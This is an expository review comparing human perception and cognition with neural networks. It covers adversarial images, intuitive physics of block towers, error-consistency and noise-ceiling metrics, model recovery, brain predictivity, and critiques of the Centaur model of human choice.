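Other adversarial images don't start from a recognizable picture. A network can confidently label a pattern of coloured shapes, or something like television static, as a "bagel" or "robin". Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 such patterns to 200 people and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen for each. One was the network's label for that pattern and the other came from a different picture. People picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

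Some people may have reasoned that a round, orange-yellow blob was more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel. In a second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore used the network's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" instead of "pinwheel". Agreement fell, but for 71 percent of the pictures, people still tended to prefer the network's first choice. In another version, people chose the best of 48 labels without trying to think like a machine. For 81 percent of the pictures, they agreed with the network more often than chance.

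The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concludes that people and machines prioritize, "or can prioritize", similar features. "Can prioritize" is the safer claim, because people who work out why a machine might label an image "bagel" have shown that they can find the cue, but they may never use it to recognize bagels in everyday life.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement between people and networks varied widely from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. It also depended on the choice of images and answer options, and when they controlled for these choices, agreement dropped almost to chance.

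Their criticism applies less to Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, which compared each pattern with an upside-down copy and asked people about ordinary categories. That experiment is the better evidence for shared cues. But seeing an image only briefly doesn't generally make people use the same cues as a network. In Geirhos and colleagues' test, people had only a fifth of a second and still went by shape almost every time. Malhotra and colleagues' participants kept ignoring patches and segment colours when they had half that time.

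The two sets of results may concern different cues. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their alterations often disrupted the edges of objects or created new ones, as well as changing the texture. People may have been responding to the edges, which are part of shape. Researchers could test this by changing only the edges in some pictures and only the texture in others, then showing both kinds for the same brief time.

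## Will the blocks fall? Visual cues against mental simulation

People can glance at a stack of blocks and judge whether it will fall, but cognitive scientists disagree about how people do this. One explanation is that people have learned what unstable stacks tend to look like. The other is that they run a rough mental simulation of how the blocks will move, somewhat like the physics engine of a video game. Researchers can build a working model of each explanation and test it on the same pictures they show to people.

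### Two ways to judge a tower

A tower with one block at each level stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block below. Suppose three cubes are each 10 centimetres wide, and each of the upper two sits 4 centimetres to the right of the one below. Either upper cube would balance on the one below if nothing were on top of it, because their centres are less than 5 centimetres apart horizontally. But the combined centre of mass of the upper two is 6 centimetres to the right of the bottom cube's centre, so they topple.

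A network can learn the task end to end from pictures labelled "falls" or "stands", without built-in information about gravity or blocks. It might learn to estimate centres of mass or rely on a simpler cue, such as how ragged the outline looks.

The simulation account owes much to a 2013 paper by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum. Their model estimates where the blocks are, adds small random errors to those positions, and applies the laws of motion to see what happens. It repeats this several times with new errors:

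P(fall) = runs in which the tower falls ÷ all runs

Random errors in the simulation will often lead the model to predict that a stable tower will fall, but seldom that an unstable one will stand. A tower of four blocks has three joints, and all of them must hold. Suppose every joint is a close call, and the simulation misjudges each one a quarter of the time, independently of the others. A stable tower then stands in only 0.75³, or 42 percent, of the runs, and a tower with one bad joint stands in 0.25 × 0.75², or 14 percent.

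### People, networks and a simulation on the same towers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*. They used 1,000 pictures of four-block towers, half of them stable, and collected judgments from people online. They trained LeNet, a small network designed to read digits, and the larger AlexNet on up to 200,000 other pictures. They ran their simulation 20 times for each tower, adding errors to the blocks' positions and shaking the base slightly.

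| | Stable towers | Unstable towers | All towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0% | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| Simulation | 40.7% | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| LeNet, 200,000 pictures | 91.3% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| LeNet, 1,000 pictures | 68.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |

People and the simulation both predicted that most of the stable towers would fall. The networks were about equally accurate on stable and unstable towers, even when they had trained on so few pictures that their overall accuracy was close to people's.

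The researchers chose the amount of noise in the simulation to match people, so its overall accuracy is not evidence that people run such a simulation. Without noise, it was right 94 percent of the time. The difference between stable and unstable towers is more informative, but caution could also explain it. Someone who answers "fall" when unsure would make the same kind of mistake, and so would a network with a lower threshold for that answer.

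The results of a further test are harder to explain by moving a network's threshold. The researchers made stable towers that looked increasingly precarious. The blocks were a metre wide, and the centre of mass of those above a joint could be up to 40 centimetres off centre. People and the simulation made more mistakes as the towers looked more precarious, and they consistently expected the most precarious ones to fall. The networks' accuracy hardly changed, and LeNet was still right about 93 percent of the most precarious towers.

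The researchers also gave the networks an out-of-distribution test, with towers of three and five blocks.

| | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |
| Simulation | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| LeNet, 200,000 pictures | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet, first trained on ImageNet | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Removing a block made the task easier for people, but the networks then did no better than chance. The networks had not learned a general rule about balance from the four-block towers.

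The comparison was uneven, though, because the simulation is a hand-built model that contains the laws of motion, and the researchers adapted it to recognize different numbers of blocks. People also have experience with stacks of many heights, but the networks had seen only one height. In *To Fall Or Not To Fall*, Li, Azimi and colleagues (2016) trained a network on more varied towers of 10 and 14 blocks, and it judged towers of 4 and 6 blocks correctly 87 percent of the time. Narrow training was therefore probably part of the problem.

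People's success with towers of other heights doesn't prove that they simulate, either. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be just as flexible if they described physical behaviour in general rather than one type of scene.

### A cue that is usually right

*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019) identifies local stability as a cue that can mislead a network. A tower is locally stable if each block would stay on the one below with nothing on top of it. The three cubes described earlier are locally stable but still fall. A tower can also stand without being locally stable, if a block sticks out too far but the weight of the blocks above holds it in place.

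The researchers made 4,000 scenes. In the easy half, local stability always agreed with the stability of the whole tower, and in the hard half it never did. A network trained on both halves got 98 percent of easy towers and 94 percent of hard ones right. A network trained only on easy towers was very accurate on new easy ones but got only 66 percent of hard ones right, because it had learned to use local stability as a shortcut.

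To correct this, the researchers attached a small second network to a late layer of the first. It tried to work out from that layer's activity whether the tower was locally stable. They then trained the main network to reduce

L = L(tower) + λ × L(cue)

where L(tower) measures its own errors and L(cue) measures those of the second network. With a negative λ, the main network lowers its loss by making the second network fail, so it learns to represent the tower in a way that makes local stability hard to read. Its accuracy on hard towers rose from 66 to 88 percent, and it remained accurate on easy ones.

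The method needed local stability labels for both easy and hard towers, so the main network's training used some information about hard towers. But those labels alone can't explain the improvement, because the network did even worse on hard towers when the researchers made λ positive to encourage it to represent local stability.

The correction also required someone to know which cue was misleading. Children playing with blocks don't have that help, although they see what happens when they let go. The researchers didn't test people, so their results don't show whether people rely on local stability too.

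### Do newer networks do better?

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, were trained on far more varied pictures than these older networks. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, with 2 and 7 billion weights, in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*. Without extra training, the models did about as well as guessing. After training on 10,000 pictures of towers with two to four blocks, they got 68 to 83 percent of new ones right, depending on the model and the height, compared with 62 to 71 percent for people.

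The models also did better than before on towers of five to seven blocks, though their accuracy fell as the towers grew, much as people's did. On photographs of real wooden towers, the larger model did better than chance only with four blocks.

Its mistakes were not much like people's, with an error consistency of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another version, trained on people's answers, reached 0.35. This version also agreed better with people about the real photographs (0.31, against 0.10) and judged the photographs more accurately. Training on people's answers, including the wrong ones, may have helped it learn cues that work outside the computer-generated scenes.

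Children also learn about blocks by handling them. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model with 8 billion weights by trial and error. The model was shown a tower whose top block was off centre, answered with a distance to move the block, and received a reward based on the result. Another copy learned from the correct distances instead. Both scored almost exactly 20 out of 20 on new towers of this kind, but slightly below zero when the block lay on the floor and needed a bigger sideways move.

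Copies that learned to judge stability directly were right about 94 percent of the time when trained by trial and error and 97 percent when trained on correct answers. On photographs of real towers, their accuracy was only 60 and 59 percent, respectively, below the human average.

Even before the extra training, the models' internal activity contained enough information for a simple classifier to tell whether a tower was stable. The researchers suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the picture were enough to reveal this. They also found that an older model that had practised moving blocks learned to judge stability faster than one that had not, so some of its knowledge carried over.

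The largest model in the 2026 study had 32 billion weights and showed no reliable advantage in transfer. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these results may not apply to them. But the smaller models, like those of ten years earlier, can beat people on familiar towers and still fail when the task changes slightly.

Video might help, since it shows what happens after a tower starts to tip. The titles of two papers from 2025 suggest disagreement about whether video is enough: *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. To find out whether a video network makes the same mistakes as people, researchers would need to test both on the same towers.

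### When people go by appearance

People may not need a simulation for some physical judgments. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, showed adults and young children a single object tilted at the edge of a table and asked which way it would fall. Simple models based on four features of the object's shape, including the position of its centre of mass, together accounted for 88 percent of the variation in adults' answers. A model using features from a network trained on ImageNet accounted for 80 percent.

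However, people expected the object to fall at smaller tilts than it really would, while all the models erred in the other direction. Random errors in a simulation would not obviously produce people's bias, because the object can fall over only one edge, and an error is about as likely to keep it upright as to tip it. People may prefer to be cautious, which makes it more plausible that caution also contributed to their mistakes with Zhang and colleagues' towers.

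Height may be another cue. In the 2016 experiments by Li and colleagues, eight people and a network judged the same towers. People were more likely to misjudge tall towers, while the network was more likely to misjudge towers several layers deep, where some blocks hid others.

People may also switch methods when a simulation would take too long. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 43 students how far they would have to tilt a cup before marbles fell out (*A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*). The students overestimated small angles, as a noisy simulation did. They underestimated large ones, and there a heuristic fitted their answers better than the simulation did. The heuristic was a weighted sum of four features: the size and shape of the marbles, the shape of the cup, and how full it was. The combined model simulates up to a certain angle and uses the heuristic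 beyond it.

The researchers set the switching point to fit people's answers, and a simpler explanation is possible. People who are unsure often give answers near the middle of the range, which would also make their estimates too large for small angles and too small for large ones. Response times could help distinguish the two explanations, because they should stop rising with the angle once people switch to the heuristic.

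There are independent reasons to expect such a switch. The paper cites an experiment by Balaban and Ullman in which people could follow only one moving object at a time in their imagination. If that limit is general, people cannot simulate every block in a collapsing tower at once, and might simulate only the part that seems likely to fail or use a cue. In *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) treat the choice between simulation and cues as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. They also note that the towers researchers use to argue for simulation are usually too complicated for simple rules, so those experiments may make simulation look more common than it is.

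Averaging answers across people can hide differences in how they judge whether blocks will fall. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) points out that most studies in this field analyse pooled answers. If some people go by height and others by how far a block sticks out, their average may resemble the output of a noisy mental simulation even though none of them ran one.

A recent memory experiment found a bias in the opposite direction. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed people a tower for one second and asked them to rebuild it on a screen, without mentioning stability. Of 56 unstable six-block towers, people rebuilt 36 as more stable than the original and 9 as less stable. With four-block towers, they rebuilt 18 as more stable and 1 as less stable.

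People expect stable towers to fall, yet remember unstable ones as steadier than they were. Noise in a simulation can explain the first bias but not, by itself, the second. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people remember how well each block sat on the one below. All the towers in the experiment were locally stable, so rebuilding them from such memories would make them steadier. If so, people's memory relies on the same cue that caused errors in Fuchs and colleagues' network.

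## Measuring how closely a network matches people

Researchers have several measures of how closely a network matches people, and a network can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the vision-language models trained on block towers judged new towers about as accurately as people did, but the larger model's mistakes were not much like people's.

### The same number of mistakes or the same mistakes

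If a person and a network each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly, both have an accuracy of 90 percent, whether they get the same ten wrong or each get a different ten wrong.

We could count the pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. But two accurate observers will agree on most pictures even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore correct for the agreement that chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their mistakes independently, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives

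expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency is 0 if the observers' mistakes are independent, 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.

If two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right, their expected agreement by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 86 pictures, κ is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Each observer made ten mistakes, so by chance they would both be wrong on about one picture, and agreeing on 86 means they were both wrong on three. If they had both been wrong on four, κ would be 0.33. One picture can change κ this much when mistakes are rare, so the test needs many pictures or difficult ones.

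### Early and recent scores

Geirhos and colleagues first calculated error consistency for several sets of pictures. The table gives the scores for the cue-conflict pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin.

| Pair | Average error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

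CORnet-S was designed to resemble the visual system of primates. At the time, it had the best results on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. Yet its mistakes were much like those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and its mistakes were no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Scores for newer networks are higher. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses distorted pictures on networks trained on huge collections from the web, reports scores between 0.15 and 0.45. Pairs of people averaged 0.489 in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which studies how people and networks group the parts of a picture. But the three studies used different pictures, so their scores can't show how much networks have improved.

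Scores for pairs of people also vary widely around the human average, from 0.150 to 0.812 in *More Accurate, Less Human*. A network that agrees poorly with one volunteer may therefore be no more unusual than another volunteer.

Small differences between networks' scores are weak evidence that one matches people better than another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added confidence intervals to a well-known ranking of networks, and every network's interval overlapped with those of the networks ranked next to it. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with them, and this gap was larger than the differences between neighbouring networks.

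### What error consistency can miss

Error consistency (κ) corrects for chance agreement, but a difference in accuracy still limits its maximum value. In the 2020 study, people recognized an average of 75 percent of black silhouettes, and networks recognized an average of 54 percent. A person and a network with exactly those accuracies must differ on at least 21 percent of the pictures, so κ can't exceed 0.56 even if the network succeeds only where the person does. A low score may therefore be partly due to the network's lower accuracy.

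A high score doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result. They consider a score of zero much more informative, because observers with the same strategy should find the same pictures difficult. But two people with the same strategy could still score close to zero if all their mistakes came from lapses of attention. The score for pairs of people is a useful check, because it shows how much consistency remains despite such lapses.

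The measure also does not distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a bicycle, they count as agreeing.

### Comparing the wrong answers

A confusion matrix records how often an observer gives each label to each kind of object, such as how often they call cats dogs. Researchers can compare the matrices of a person and a network even if the two saw different pictures. But the matrices can be similar even when the person and the network mistook different cats for dogs.

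Misclassification agreement, a stricter measure, uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong label, again corrected for chance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that this measure and error consistency can give opposite results. When the contrast was very low, people tended to fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers. With another distortion, they were less likely to fail on the same pictures, but when they did, they often gave the same wrong answer.

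### Tests matched to human difficulty

Comparisons across distortions have another problem. Researchers can blur a picture or add noise to it at several strengths, but there is no obvious way to tell which amount of blur matches which amount of noise. Xu and colleagues propose ranking distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy:

difficulty score = (L − L₀) / s₀

L is the average log-odds of a correct answer on the distorted pictures, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). L₀ is the same average for undistorted pictures, and s₀ is its standard deviation. Suppose people get about 90 percent of the undistorted pictures right, which is a log-odds of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If blur reduces their accuracy to 70 percent, a log-odds of 0.85, the score is (0.85 − 2.2) / 0.3 = −4.5. Any noise that gives the same score is as hard for people as the blur.

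The researchers applied this to existing data on 14 sets of altered pictures and found four levels of difficulty. They then compared people with 31 networks, leaving out the hardest level because people were only guessing there. For each network, they divided its agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

Which networks were most like people depended on how distorted the images were. With mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, which are image networks built like those behind chatbots. With severe distortions, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like. Averaging over all the distortions would have hidden this reversal. Networks trained on both pictures and text matched people well at both levels, but no network came close to matching people as well as people match each other.

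Only four people saw each distortion at each strength, so the human baseline is uncertain. The types of network also differed in training data, and Xu and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from design. Pictures that are equally hard for people can also differ in difficulty for a network, so unequal accuracy can still lower its error consistency.

### Similarity judgments and the noise ceiling

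Some comparisons use tasks that have no correct answers. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, people see three photographs and choose the one that fits least well with the other two. Researchers have collected 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 photographs.

To predict a choice, researchers measure how similar a network's internal responses to the photographs are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for an apple and a banana, 1.5 for the apple and a tennis ball, and 0 for the banana and the ball. The ball is the odd one out if the apple and banana belong together, so its probability is

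P(ball) = e² / (e² + e¹·⁵ + e⁰) = 0.57

The same formula gives 0.35 for the banana and 0.08 for the apple.

People don't all choose the same photograph, and this sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how well any model can do. If six of ten people choose the ball, three the banana and one the apple, a model that makes one prediction for everyone can be right at most 60 percent of the time.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated the ceiling for the odd-one-out task from 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 sets of photographs. They predicted each person's answer from the most common answer among the other 29 and were right 67.8 percent of the time. A network that predicts 65 percent of the choices is therefore close to that ceiling.

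The noise ceiling counts every difference between people as noise. If some people consistently group things by colour and others by use, a model given each respondent's identity could score above the ceiling. A network can also reach the ceiling without working the way people do.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a similar standard for internal activity. A network would have to behave like people, and its internal activity could differ from an individual's brain activity no more than one individual's brain activity differs from another's.

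### When the wrong model wins

Networks usually predict people's similarity judgments better if researchers first adjust the networks' internal responses to fit people's choices. A common method multiplies the responses by a table of adjustable weights, which has a million entries for a layer with 1,000 units. The researchers then test the adjusted network on new pictures, but the network that predicts best may not be the one most like people.

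Avitan and Golan tested this conclusion with a method called model recovery, which uses artificial data from a known source. They took 20 image networks and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted each network to about 4.5 million human choices and adjusted the randomness of its answers to match people's.
2. They chose one of the fitted networks and had it generate artificial choices.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to these choices from scratch, as if the choices had come from people.
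4. They checked whether the network that had generated the choices also predicted new ones best.

They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, with each network generating the data in 30 of the runs. A random pick would be right 5 percent of the time. With a few thousand artificial choices, the network that had generated the data won in fewer than 20 percent of the runs. With 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, it won in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, it won in fewer than 80 percent.

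The mistakes were systematic. One network, a version of ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, often ranked first at predicting data from other networks. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average when predicting their own data.

Networks with more units have more weights to adjust, which may be one reason, but giving every network the same number didn't help. The method also couldn't reliably identify broader types of network. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best-matching one had the same type of training as the true source only 73.7 percent of the time, even though there were just three types.

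The fitting itself seems to be a major cause, because it pulled all the networks' similarities towards people's and made the networks harder to tell apart. Networks that had needed large changes to fit people were especially hard to recover. They probably had to learn those changes again from the artificial data, while a network that started closer to people needed less adjustment.

### Good predictions or the right explanation

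Researchers can compare networks with people before or after adjusting each network to fit the human data. If every network may be adjusted, several will fit well, and the fit no longer reveals which one was most like people to begin with. Without adjustment, the differences between networks are clearer, but perhaps none of them fits.

Avitan and Golan found the same trade-off when they varied how much they could adjust the networks. More adjustment improved the predictions but made it harder to identify the network that had produced the data. With the most flexible fit to real human choices, several networks came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

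The exact recovery rates depend on the 20 networks and on this task. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because the true model, the human mind, is not among the candidates. Avitan and Golan's simulations also don't show how serious the problem is for brain recordings, which contain much richer data than a choice among three pictures. But studies of brain recordings show signs of it too. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks of different designs in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, and all nine predicted activity in a human visual area well after training and fitting.

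Whether accurate prediction is enough depends on what the model is for. A device that reads brain signals can use an accurate model regardless of how the model works internally. Scientists who want to explain the brain need more than accurate predictions. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help. The same question arises for Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

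Avitan and Golan suggest testing networks on pictures chosen because the networks respond to them differently, which should separate the candidates with fewer trials. They also suggest limiting the adjustments. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) does this by allowing only the kinds of adjustment needed to match one animal's brain responses to another's. If these are enough to fit a good model but too few to make a bad one fit, researchers may be able to tell models apart without giving up accurate predictions.

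### More accurate, but no closer

For years, networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that monkeys and people use for this task. Engineers who built more accurate networks seemed to be producing better models of the brain as a by-product.

Linsley and colleagues found that networks' predictions of neurons' responses on Brain-Score improved with accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70 percent, then got worse among more accurate networks. At about 70 percent, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted the responses about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

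The researchers found similar reversals in a second set of monkey recordings and in maps that players of an online game had made of the important regions in pictures. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data tended to predict the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, neither the amount of data nor any other design choice the researchers examined made a clear difference.

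None of these three comparisons looked at mistakes picture by picture, so they don't show that more accurate networks make less human-like mistakes. Two used neurons from monkeys, and the third used people's opinions about which parts of a picture matter. Geirhos and colleagues had compared mistakes picture by picture in 2020, using 16 networks. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes but less consistent on ordinary photographs, and accuracy made no difference on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. In Pajot and colleagues' work on geometric shapes, networks trained on more data responded more like people.

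The decline isn't inevitable, because a different kind of training can bring networks closer to people even if greater accuracy alone no longer does. When Linsley and his colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of pictures as the players, the networks also became better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons responded.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Tests such as Brain-Score use a network to predict brain activity. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also used neurons to predict the activity of the network's units. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

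Predicting neurons from a network's units can give a different result from predicting the units from the neurons. Suppose a network has units for an object's shape, its colour and a watermark, while the recorded neurons respond only to shape and colour. The units can predict the neurons perfectly, because the fitting can give the watermark unit a weight of zero, but the neurons can't predict the watermark unit. The usual test, which predicts neurons from units, would miss this kind of shortcut feature.

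The recordings came from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which looked at 1,320 pictures of objects (Muzellec and Kar, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, 2025). A further 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

Networks that explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When the researchers compared the two monkeys, each one's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. This suggests that the mismatch is a real difference between networks and brains, not something the method always produces. But the researchers recorded from only 288 sites, a tiny sample of the cortex, so some of the unpredictable units might match unrecorded neurons.

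The units that neurons predicted best were also better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. A network's strategy may therefore differ from people's in the poorly predicted units, although the test doesn't show what those units respond to.

Other work also suggests that a network can fit brain data well and still differ from the brain in other ways. Some brain areas respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and so do some network units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that such units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of these brain areas. So a network can predict a face area's responses well without the face-selective units that seem to be its counterpart.

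In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec notes that larger networks and networks optimized for a single task were better at predicting neurons, but that neurons were worse at predicting these networks. Networks trained for several meaningful tasks could improve in both directions.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) reduced the mismatch by adding a training penalty that concentrated the variation in a network's activity across pictures in fewer directions. The share of the network's activity that monkey neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 percent, but the network became worse at predicting the neurons' activity.

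The higher score may mean the network lost some features the brain doesn't use. But a network whose units vary in fewer ways may just be easier to predict. Testing whether its mistakes on individual pictures had become more like people's would help tell these explanations apart.

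## Networks trained on human choices: the case of Centaur

Most of the networks described so far learned to do a task, and researchers then compared them with people. A network can also learn to predict what people will do. Suppose people in an experiment look at a few tarot cards and guess whether it will rain. The loss of a network learning the task rises when it gets the weather wrong, while the loss of a network learning to predict people rises when it gets the person's guess wrong, even if that guess was a mistake.

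A network trained on people's answers may reproduce a human heuristic just because the heuristic is in its training data, as Ma and Peters warned. It may also learn a shortcut of its own that predicts people's answers but has little to do with how they reach them. Critics think this happened with Centaur, the best-known network of this kind.

### Ten million choices as text

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. The collection, Psych-101, includes experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning. One transcript describes two slot machines, B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost eight points, pressed B and got nothing, and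 pressed B again and won a point.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, by training it further on the new data. They left the original weights unchanged and added a new set 0.15 percent as large. The network learned to predict each of a participant's responses from the text before it. Its loss was the average of −ln p over those responses alone, where p is the probability it gave to the participant's actual response. Giving two options equal probability produces a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Researchers use the same measure to score the finished network, and lower scores are better.

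### New people and altered tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models built by hand for the individual experiments. Centaur's average score of 0.44 is equivalent to always giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64 percent. The cognitive models' score of 0.56 is equivalent to 57 percent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

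Testing a model on new participants in a familiar experiment is a weak test for shortcut features, just as testing an image classifier on new photographs of cows on grass is. The researchers therefore also tested Centaur out of distribution.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
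| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story had magic carpets instead of spaceships. Psych-101 contained slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It also contained no studies of logical reasoning.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, adding each of its own choices to the transcript. In one slot-machine task, it scored about as many points as people did (an average of 54.1, against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

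Centaur's developers claim that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They think it can help researchers find a theory of the mind, though they don't present it as a finished one. In their example, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority.

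A weighted mixture of two heuristics, weighting all experts equally and following the best expert, then fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The mixture is easy to understand, and its fit doesn't depend on how Centaur works. But the researchers fitted it to data from the same experiment that had led them to it, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

### Predicting choices without the task

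In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) asked how much of Centaur's success comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed B five times in a row, B is a good guess for the sixth press, whatever the experiment is about.

They examined four experiments. In a slot-machine task with 30 options, they removed the aim of the game, the payoffs and all the feedback, leaving little more than the list of options and the person's past choices. In a task where people judged something from several cues, they deleted the cues and kept the series of answers. In a task without a meaningful sequence, they kept the task but removed the earlier choices.

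Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but it did poorly in other tasks when it wasn't shown people's past choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of its advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur might have worked out the task from the text that Xie and Zhu had left in. They tested three further changes on the four tasks where Centaur had done best:

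- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, chose and won.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

With no instructions or with the false order, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and it beat the original Llama on two. With only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But in every task it predicted people's choices best with the original text, so it was using some of the information they removed.

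#### How strong is the charge?

The false order is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record showed participants who were not answering "J" every time. A person asked to predict a participant's next choice would also learn to ignore the order. News coverage made it sound like an ordinary test of obedience, with Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* giving the order as "Please choose option A." *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly argues that Centaur is continuing a story about someone taking part in the experiment, rather than taking part itself.

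Removing the instructions also leaves many clues about the task. In one task, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. The record includes each tree's leaves and branches, the garden, the person's choice and the points it earned, which is enough to work out much of the task.

The cognitive models were also easy to beat in these tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists the models' scores beside those for random guessing, where lower is better. In the garden task, the cognitive model scored 0.91, worse than the 0.69 for guessing. In another of the four tasks, the cognitive model scored 1.04, slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing. A network could therefore beat these models even if it had learned very little about the participants.

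The test that gave Centaur only past choices is harder to dismiss, because there was no task to infer. It shows that past choices can be enough to beat some cognitive models, but not that Centaur makes no use of a task description when given one.

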